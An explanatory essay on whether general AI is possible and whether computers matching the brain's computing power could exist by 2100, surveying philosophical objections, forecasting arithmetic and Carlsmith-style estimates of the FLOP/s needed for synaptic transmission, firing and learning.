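# Whether strong general AI is feasible, and whether hardware able to simulate a human mind could exist by 2100

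## The question and the terms it uses

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can. Some forecasters expect one this century without expecting a Singularity, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise of machine intelligence beyond human level that transforms the world in unpredictable ways. They reason that the brain is a physical organ, so a computer could in principle do its work, and that researchers can estimate how much computing that work takes. They argue that computers with that capacity could exist by 2100, if they do not already, and that people could learn to program them through ordinary research, without needing machines to redesign themselves at runaway speed.

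The case involves four claims, and its defenders need only the first three:

1. General AI is possible: a large enough computer could do whatever a human brain can do.
2. Enough hardware will exist: somebody will have a computer that large by 2100.
3. People will know how to use it: somebody will find the program that turns the computer into a general AI.
4. A Singularity will follow.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) base the possibility claim on the physical Church-Turing thesis. This is the thesis that a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory and time) can compute anything a physical system can. If a brain's activity is a computation in this sense, some computer can reproduce it. But they point out that this does not make the computation feasible,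 since it might need a bigger machine than anyone can build.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that the field had enough hardware but not enough knowledge, which is also a coherent position. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), by his student, the roboticist Hans Moravec, reports McCarthy's view that existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence and that what the field lacked was theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec himself thought the computers of the early 1970s were far too small. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that the computers of 2020 already met the estimates he found most plausible. He did not infer that general AI was close, because someone still has to create the software. In machine learning, where a program acquires its abilities by training on examples, creating the software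 also takes hardware, and a computer powerful enough to run a general AI could be far too small to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a picture but took about a billion times as many to train.

For the step from general AI to a Singularity, Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, offers a simple piece of bookkeeping. Let A be the arrival of human-level AI within 100 years, B the rapid and repeated self-improvement of those machines, and C the transformation of the world that follows. Then

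p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A),

where p(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could put p(A) and p(B|A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and p(C|B) anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 percent for a Singularity, and multiplying the high ends gives a little over 70 percent. Now take somebody who chooses 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B given A and 0.3 for C given B. All three numbers fall within the narrower ranges that Nielsen calls moderate, and the product is just under 5 percent. This person thinks general AI likely and a Singularity unlikely, and there is nothing confused about it.

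A commenter on Nielsen's essay objected that anyone who gives every step a middling probability can lower the total just by dividing the chain into more steps. Nielsen replied that splitting a step doesn't change the total, since the probabilities of the parts must multiply to the probability of the original step. He is right about the algebra, but the objection still applies when someone estimates each probability by intuition, and this is as true of the four claims above as of his three events.

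Two sources also give substantive reasons for stopping short of a Singularity. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts that AI will transform the world this century through a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society adapt together to gradual advances, though it does not rule out a more abrupt change. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that the case for a Singularity depends on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported.

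People who seem to disagree about dates are sometimes answering different questions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), technologists said when they expected computers to be as capable as the brain. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said "Soon" and talked about the falling price of raw computing. The economist Robin Hanson said about a century if people manage to emulate brains and two to four centuries if they don't, so his answer depends on what people learn how to do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to ask about machines as intelligent "and as conscious" as humans, and his answer of well over 100 years could be right even if Schmidhuber's is too.

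Brooks's added word points to an old ambiguity in the phrase "strong AI". Forecasters have used it for general AI, while the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, rather than just behave as if it had one. An essay in The New Atlantis discusses whether a digital computer would be a mind, and whether it would be conscious, if someone discovered the program that a human mind runs and ran it on that computer. The essay treats the question as open. A forecast of general AI can also leave it open, because a machine that does a chemist's work as well as a chemist counts toward general AI whether or not it experiences anything.

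### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Most estimates of how much computing a brain does begin with its cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. In the textbook account that Carlsmith sets out, a neuron has a main body, branching extensions called dendrites that collect signals from other neurons, and a long fiber called the axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and charged atoms flow in, causing a brief jump in voltage called a spike.

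The spike travels down the axon to its endings, which meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that drift across a thin gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, moving that neuron's voltage slightly toward or away from its own threshold. Neuroscientists summarize the size of this effect in one number, the synapse's weight, which changes with the history of activity in both neurons. A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, or about 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. Brain cells also signal in other ways, such as through widely diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of this a model has to include.

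### How to measure a computer

The number 10<sup>14</sup> is a one followed by fourteen zeros, or a hundred trillion. Powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents, so 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>3</sup> synapses each have 10<sup>14</sup> synapses in total. The notation makes large gaps look small. A computer that performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second is a thousand times as fast as one that performs 10<sup>14</sup>.

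The usual measure of computer speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as some significant digits and an exponent. The number of significant digits is called the precision. With 64 bits (binary digits) per number, a computer keeps about 16 decimal digits; with 32 bits, about seven; with 16 bits in the most common format, about three. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry, so the same chip can do much more of it. Carlsmith lists the V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at roughly 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. It reaches that speed only with 16-bit multiplication, and runs at less than a tenth of that speed at 64 bits. Two speeds are comparable only at the same precision, because an exaflop (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s) is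 much harder to reach at 64 bits than at 16.

Older forecasts use MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or "ops". Neither unit converts exactly into FLOP/s, but many writers treat them as interchangeable in order-of-magnitude estimates.

Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory to hold the data and enough memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which it can move data from memory to the processor. A processor without data sits idle, however high its rated FLOP/s. For example, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which a single modern graphics chip can supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which is about four to seven times what the chip holds.

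### Simulation, emulation and matching performance

A computer might stand in for a brain in three ways, and they do not need the same amount of hardware.

A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, whatever happens inside it. An emulation reproduces the outputs by way of the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. (Many neuroscientists use "brain simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neurons.) Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference into symbols. Let a system have a state x(t) at time t, receive inputs I, and produce outputs O:

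x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule f updates the system's state from one moment to the next, and the rule g determines its behavior from that state. A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same as f except for a one-to-one relabeling of states.

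This definition is too demanding for brains if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original brain might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An emulation of a particular person's entire brain is called a whole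 brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons.

The remaining option is to match the brain's performance by other means. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its designers did not need to reproduce his moves or his neurons. General AI would require this kind of success across all intellectual work. Carlsmith also frames his question in terms of the relation between inputs and outputs. His sample tasks include reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a scientific paper within a week.

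He also explains why a brain is an imperfect guide to the hardware such a machine needs. Someone planning a brick bridge might learn from an old bridge that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not how few would do, since the old bridge may be wasteful. Similarly, an estimate based on the brain can show that some number of FLOP/s is enough for general AI, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. An emulation has less room to save computation, because it must keep the brain's causal structure at the chosen level of detail.

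### What it means for the hardware to exist

"Enough hardware" is easiest to achieve if it means the largest machine in the world. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the requirement at 100 million MIPS and the biggest supercomputers of the day at a few million, so they were already within a factor of a hundred. He thought this mattered little, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of humans are available. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their computers cost less than people do, and suggested a price of about $1,000. That requires a 20,000-fold drop from the supercomputer's price, on top of the increase in speed. An intermediate reading is the computers that AI researchers can actually use. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, allowed up to a decade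 between the first supercomputer with enough power and comparable machines in the hands of people working on general AI.

Matching the brain's energy efficiency is harder still. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Bostrom told IEEE Spectrum that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, perhaps performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per joule of energy. A supercomputer that draws two megawatts uses 100,000 times the brain's power. That is too much for a robot that has to carry its own computer, but a research laboratory would only have to pay for the electricity.

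Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs at a different speed from the original. Suppose a computer has enough memory but only a thousandth of the FLOP/s needed to run in real time. It would take nearly 17 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, and almost three years to simulate one day. This could be a major success as a neuroscience experiment, but as general AI it would fail Carlsmith's tasks, which have deadlines. Running for longer makes up for a lack of speed much more easily than a lack of memory, because the computer still has to store the whole model.

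### The comparison behind the classic forecasts

Forecasters such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil compared two quantities: R, the operations per second that a brain's work requires, and A, the operations per second that computers make available. If A doubles every d years, it reaches R after

d × log<sub>2</sub>(R/A) years,

where the logarithm is just the number of doublings needed.

Bostrom did this calculation for supercomputers. The fastest one in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. His low value of R, taken from Moravec, was 10<sup>14</sup>, which is about 67 times as much, or six doublings. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, that gave him a date between 2004 and 2008. His high value of R, 10<sup>17</sup>, moved the date only to between 2015 and 2024. A thousandfold difference between estimates of R adds ten doublings, which take ten to fifteen years at those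 rates.

An error in R therefore changes the estimated date much less than an error in d does. If each doubling took five years, the sixteen doublings to Bostrom's high value would take until the late 2070s. If growth stopped early, A would never reach R. So for a deadline as distant as 2100, the rate of progress in chip-making could matter more than a tenfold difference in the neuroscientific estimate of R.

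The largest machines eventually passed both of Bostrom's values. Carlsmith lists Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in 2020, at 64-bit precision. No general AI appeared with it. Perhaps R was too low, the hardware was too expensive to use on the problem, or McCarthy was right about the missing Einsteins.

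## Whether a computer could do what a brain does

An estimate of the computing power behind a brain's work is useful only if a computer can do that work at all. The best-known argument that it can starts from the brain itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
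3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops people from using the capacity, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. In the first premise, a machine is any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The body's other organs all seem to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception.

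The second premise rests on physics. A computer can simulate a physical process by applying the laws of nature over small steps of time. Shorter steps and more digits per number reduce the errors, so in principle the simulation can be as accurate as anyone likes. Doing this for every particle in a brain would emulate the brain. The computer would have to be enormous, and the argument assumes the physical Church-Turing thesis, a conjecture about nature that could be false for brains.

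Critics have attacked all three premises, and which one they attack matters for a forecast of general AI. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block attack the third. They allow that an emulated brain might behave exactly like a person, but deny that it would therefore understand anything or be conscious. If they are right, the machine could still do a chemist's work. The philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that a computer could produce the behavior at all. If any of them is right, no amount of hardware will give a computer general intelligence.

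### Understanding and consciousness

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules for copying out other characters, and passes those back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a fluent speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, only manipulates symbols by their shapes, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

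Many critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers have not settled this. But Searle's story assumes a program that answers questions as well as a fluent speaker does, so it can hardly be evidence that such a program is impossible. Chalmers avoids Searle's and Block's objections by measuring intelligence only by a system's outputs. He points out that a machine with apparently superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

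He also thinks that Searle is wrong about consciousness, and his argument applies to behavior too. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighboring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they respond as before, and the person's behavior doesn't change. If the surgeon replaces the remaining neurons one by one, behavior stays the same at each step, so the resulting wholly artificial brain does everything the original did.

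As an argument about behavior, this reduces a question about the whole brain to a question about its parts. If a device can replace any one neuron, devices can replace all 86 billion, along with any other parts of the brain that affect its behavior. The argument can't show that the first device is possible. Chalmers concedes that if a neuron's responses were not computable, no program could replace it.

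During the replacement, the person's consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. For it to vanish suddenly, replacing one neuron, or one tiny part of a neuron, would have to take someone from full experience to none. If it faded, the person would at some point have only a fraction of their former experience (black and white instead of color, say) but behave normally and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts are organized, whatever they are made of. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

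Somebody who believes that consciousness is essentially biological can resist this argument. The devices guarantee the same behavior, so a person who has them will insist that nothing has changed whether or not that is true, which means their insistence isn't evidence either way. Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible for the procedure to turn everyone into zombies, beings that behave like people but experience nothing.

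### Chaos and noise

The chaotic behavior of connected neurons seems to undermine the claim that a simulation can be as close as anyone likes. Suppose a computer stores numbers to 16 decimal digits and, purely for illustration, that any error in the simulated brain doubles every 10 milliseconds. The smallest rounding error then grows as large as the signals themselves after 53 doublings, or about half a second. Each extra digit delays this by about 33 milliseconds. To follow one brain through a day, the computer would need about 2.6 million digits per number, and somebody would have to measure the brain's starting state just as precisely, which is impossible.

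A brain could not pass this test, because its synapses release their chemicals partly at random and its molecules jostle with heat. If the same brain could live through the same morning twice, the two histories would soon diverge. But the person would speak the same language, remember the same childhood and be equally good at chemistry both times, and these stable features are what an emulation has to reproduce. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own noise, and why Chalmers asks only for "approximate patterns of behavior". Random numbers with the right statistics can replace the noise. Similarly, a meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next year, but can simulate a realistic year of Oslo weather. The standard for general AI is lower still, because the machine doesn't have to copy anyone.

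Systematic errors, however, can add up because they all push the same way. If a model makes every neuron slightly too excitable, the simulated brain may have a seizure when the real one would not. How much biological detail is needed to prevent this is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much computing power an emulation needs far more than whether one is possible.

### Gödel's theorem and quantum brains

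Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that no machine can match the human mind. The theorem concerns systems of axioms and proof rules that a machine could apply and that are strong enough for basic arithmetic. For any such system, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when the system can't prove it. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove G, and so G is true. A computer that prints out proofs is such a system. Lucas argued that a human can see that G is true although the computer can't prove it, and that the same holds for any computer. Penrose later defended a version of the argument.

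The usual reply to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the human has to know that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a short list of familiar axioms. But nobody could know that a program emulating a mathematician's brain is consistent, and it probably wouldn't be, since mathematicians sometimes believe contradictory things. An emulated mathematician would make guesses and mistakes like a real one, and would be just as able to follow Gödel's proof.

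Chalmers has another reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers. Penrose believes that the brain's special abilities come from a physical process. Engineers might learn to build devices that use the same process, so general AI would still be possible. But this reply doesn't support the claim that a computer could do a brain's work. Forecasts based on FLOP/s also still depend on Penrose being wrong, because if he is right, no number of arithmetic operations could reproduce the process.

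Penrose suggests that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. He locates them in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. For him to be right, the brain must do more than obey quantum mechanics, as all matter does. An ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum system will do, though the work may grow exponentially with the system's size. If the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, emulating it on ordinary hardware might take an impractical amount of computation, but its behavior would still be computable.

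Either kind of quantum brain would need delicate quantum states to survive in warm, wet tissue, and Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long they would last. The states in question are superpositions, in which a particle has no single definite location. Decoherence is the destruction of a superposition by contact with the surroundings, which carry away information about where the particle is. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be in a superposition of inside and outside, about 10 nanometers apart, and a collision between any one of them and a water molecule would be enough to end it. The superposition lasts for roughly

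τ ≈ 1/(N × n × σ × v),

where N is the number of ions, n the density of the particles that hit them, σ the target area that an ion presents to such a particle, and v their relative speed. This comes to about 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds. A neuron takes 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> seconds to fire, which is at least 10<sup>16</sup> times as long.

Tegmark's approximations were crude, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about 10<sup>-14</sup> seconds. He calculated about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds for microtubules, while the electrical disturbances Penrose has in mind take about five million times as long to travel along a short tube. He concluded that the brain processes involved in thinking are classical, and that neuroscientists who leave quantum effects out of their models are not making a fundamental mistake.

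Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, agree that decoherence rules out the model that Penrose developed with the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They reject Tegmark's broader conclusion because he calculated decoherence times only for specific cases. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply that borrows Tegmark's title, defends a theory in which a person's thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects that survive decoherence. Quantum computers use different effects, so the theory gives no reason to think that the brain is a quantum computer. It would rule out emulation only if thoughts influenced the brain in a way that no program could reproduce. Even Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, sees little reason to believe that they do, though he says the matter is not entirely settled.

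### Rules and mathematical models

Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human intelligence does not work by following explicit rules. A skilled driver sees what to do without applying rules that anyone could write down, so the many AI researchers then trying to write such rules would fail. Chalmers replies that a brain can work without rules of thought and still be a mechanism. The rules in an emulation describe how a neuron's voltage responds to its inputs, so nobody has to write down how to drive. Nobody has to do so for artificial neural networks either, because they acquire skills as training adjusts the strengths of their connections.

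Landgrebe and Smith argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one, and that a machine without human-like dialogue would not be a general AI. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) extends this argument to complex systems in general, including the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such systems keep evolving, never settle into equilibrium and have no fixed set of possible states. The paper argues that mathematics can model them only partially and approximately, so no program can reproduce their behavior. The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A long enough record of an ergodic process has the same statistics as the whole process, so a model that fits the record will keep working. Conversations are not ergodic, because speakers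 keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions.

If this is right, there will be no general AI however fast computers become. But predicting a conversation is a different task from taking part in one. Two friends can talk over dinner even though nobody has an equation for what they will say. A program in the place of one friend has to reply sensibly to what the other has just said, as chatbots already do to some extent, and an approximate model may be good enough for that. The emulation argument is harder for a critic to answer. If neurons behave lawfully, a program that models neurons will converse without containing any model of conversation. The critic would have to show that nobody can model neurons well enough either, and this doesn't follow from the complexity and unpredictability of the whole organism.

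### Whether anyone could find the program

A suitable program might exist and still be beyond anyone's power to find. Chalmers's second argument for AI speaks to this worry:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI.
3. Therefore, unless something stops them, there will be AI.

Evolution had no foresight or understanding. People have some of both, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. One objection is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, every intelligent species will find that this happened on its own planet. Human existence therefore shows that a blind process can produce intelligence, but is weak evidence about how often one does. Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes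 the second more plausible and means that anyone who believes evolution was extraordinarily lucky must deny the first.

A more exact argument that the search is hopeless comes from the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that cognition is computation, and so that a program with human-like behavior exists. Then they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to find one by machine learning under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, present or future, and she has perfect data in the form of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. She needs a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

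Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all behaviors, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviors a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behavior at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. So Dr. Ingenia only has to do a little better than chance, and her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

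van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this task is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n<sup>3</sup>. The number may instead grow like 2<sup>n</sup>. When n is 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The paper concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

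The proof uses a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Someone supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and promises that either a short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. This would solve an intractable problem efficiently, so she can't have such a method.

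Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found the gap in the proof. The examples in the puzzle can follow any pattern, while Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior, which is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for instance, obeys the rules of chess. Her method could work on people and fail on the puzzle, so the puzzle's difficulty doesn't show that her task is impossible. The proof does establish that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy adds that the mathematics would be the same if "human-like intelligence" were replaced with "recognizing the photographs in ImageNet", a standard test collection. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to recognize those photographs, but machines learned to do it years ago.

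A better proof would need an exact definition of human-like behavior, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, are believed to learn from photographs easily because their design suits the structure of natural images, and some other design might suit human behavior. One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behavior that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the results without the key. But no human could predict them either, so a general AI would not have to. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof fails and that similar ones face the same obstacles, not that he has shown general AI to be learnable.

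*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) considers a related argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that a machine must solve the frame problem to think as humans do. This is roughly the problem of working out what a change in the world does and does not affect, and it is computationally intractable in general. But Fodor did not claim that humans always solve it exactly, and a machine would not have to do so to match them.

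The same paper uses evolution to argue against the whole family of intractability arguments. If humans are the product of physical processes on Earth, then a physical process has already found human-level intelligence. If finding it is nevertheless intractable, then either the common belief about NP-hard problems is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth and humans exist only because it did. Guerzhoy would rather doubt the belief about NP-hard problems. Someone could consistently accept the unlikely event instead, and would then have a reason to expect machine learning to fail where evolution succeeded by luck. Even then, emulation could still be possible, because copying a working brain does not require repeating the search that produced it.

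## Counting the brain's signals to estimate the computing power needed

Carlsmith's main estimate uses what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals passing between brain cells and estimates how much arithmetic each one takes. Events inside a neuron can affect what a person says or does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A program that reproduced each neuron's signals in response to the same inputs would therefore do what the brain does, even if it left out most of the cells' inner chemistry.

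Carlsmith adds up four costs:

total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signaling.

Synaptic transmission is the effect that a spike has on the neuron at the far side of a synapse. A firing decision is the step from all of a neuron's inputs to a spike or no spike. Learning covers the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons, and "other signaling" covers everything else, such as chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue. The cost of synaptic transmission is itself a product:

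synapses × average spikes per second × operations per spike.

The most common kind of published estimate consists of this product and nothing else.

### How many spikes reach synapses each second

Estimates of the number of synapses range from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. A synapse is 200 to 500 nanometers across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see one, and synapses start to decay soon after death.

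The average firing rate is more uncertain. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10.

The brain's energy use suggests that even this is too high. After each spike, a neuron uses energy to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated from this energy use that neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds. When he chose figures that all probably understated the energy used per spike, the average still came to only 0.94. By his calculation, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body.

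The recordings are compatible with this if electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers could overlook them. Carlsmith gives the energy evidence the most weight and uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. But Lennie's figure covers only the cortex, and about 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. This probably matters less than it seems to, because the cerebellum may have a much smaller share of the synapses.

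A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Multiplying the low figures gives 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10<sup>13</sup> events per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 = 10<sup>15</sup>. The two high figures may not both be right, since a spike that reaches more synapses presumably uses more energy. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> events per second, well inside Carlsmith's range. This is hardly an independent check, because AI Impacts' estimate comes from the same multiplication, using 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

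### How much arithmetic each spike needs

In the simplest model, a synaptic event takes one addition. When a spike arrives, the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either happens or doesn't.

The addition doesn't have to be very precise either. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence for figures between 0.25 and 5 bits, and Lahiri and Ganguli suggested in 2013 that some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths, or one bit. A neuron's voltage seems to carry 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, so the operations he counts are much less demanding than the 64-bit ones that engineers use to rate supercomputers.

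In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations, rather than one, for the effect of a spike arriving at a neuron. When the spike arrives, channels in the receiving neuron open and then close again, so the effect rises and falls over about 20 milliseconds. The shape of this curve can matter because two inputs may push a neuron over its threshold if they arrive close together but not if they arrive further apart. A model that treats each input as an instantaneous jump may therefore get the timing of the next spike wrong. Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought a model could summarize these curves fairly easily or leave them out.

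Synapses are also unreliable. The probability that a spike triggers the release of a given packet of chemicals varies from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. Carlsmith thinks a computer could imitate this with random numbers and little computation, and many network models omit it, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him that the brain might control the randomness in more complicated ways. For his high estimate, Carlsmith allows 100 operations per event, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for other details the simple model omits. Synaptic transmission then requires between 10<sup>13</sup> × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

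This count assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving, and no other assumption affects the result as much. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed time steps. With a step every millisecond, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses need 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of synaptic events. Carlsmith sees the extra work as an engineering problem, because a simple model has nothing to calculate at a silent synapse. Some simulations already update synapses only when spikes arrive. But if silent synapses do change in ways that matter, his range is too low by a few orders of magnitude.

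### Firing decisions, learning and other signals

A brain has far more synapses than neurons, but modelling firing decisions still takes substantial computing power because a neuron's voltage changes all the time and a typical model recalculates it at every time step. A model that does one operation every 10 milliseconds needs 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A standard set of equations for the channels in a neuron's membrane needs about a million. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, this comes to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the same range as for synaptic transmission. Carlsmith thinks the membrane equations are probably more than is needed, though some neuroscientists use equations that take much more computation.

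The computing power needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what learning rules the brain uses. Some of the changes involved are slow: in adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the small spines that receive signals on dendrites disappear or form over two weeks. Even if modeling each such change took a lot of arithmetic, it would add little to the computation already needed for 10<sup>14</sup> events per second. Changes in synaptic weights can be much faster. One classic rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and takes perhaps three to five operations per update. The standard method for training artificial neural networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, since each forward pass through the network requires a backward pass that takes about as much computation.

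Carlsmith also considers how the brain uses energy. Lennie attributed 54 percent of the cortex's energy use to spikes and to keeping neurons ready to fire, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, including learning would at most double the estimate of total computation. But this assumption could easily be wrong, because a chemical process that uses very little energy can take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

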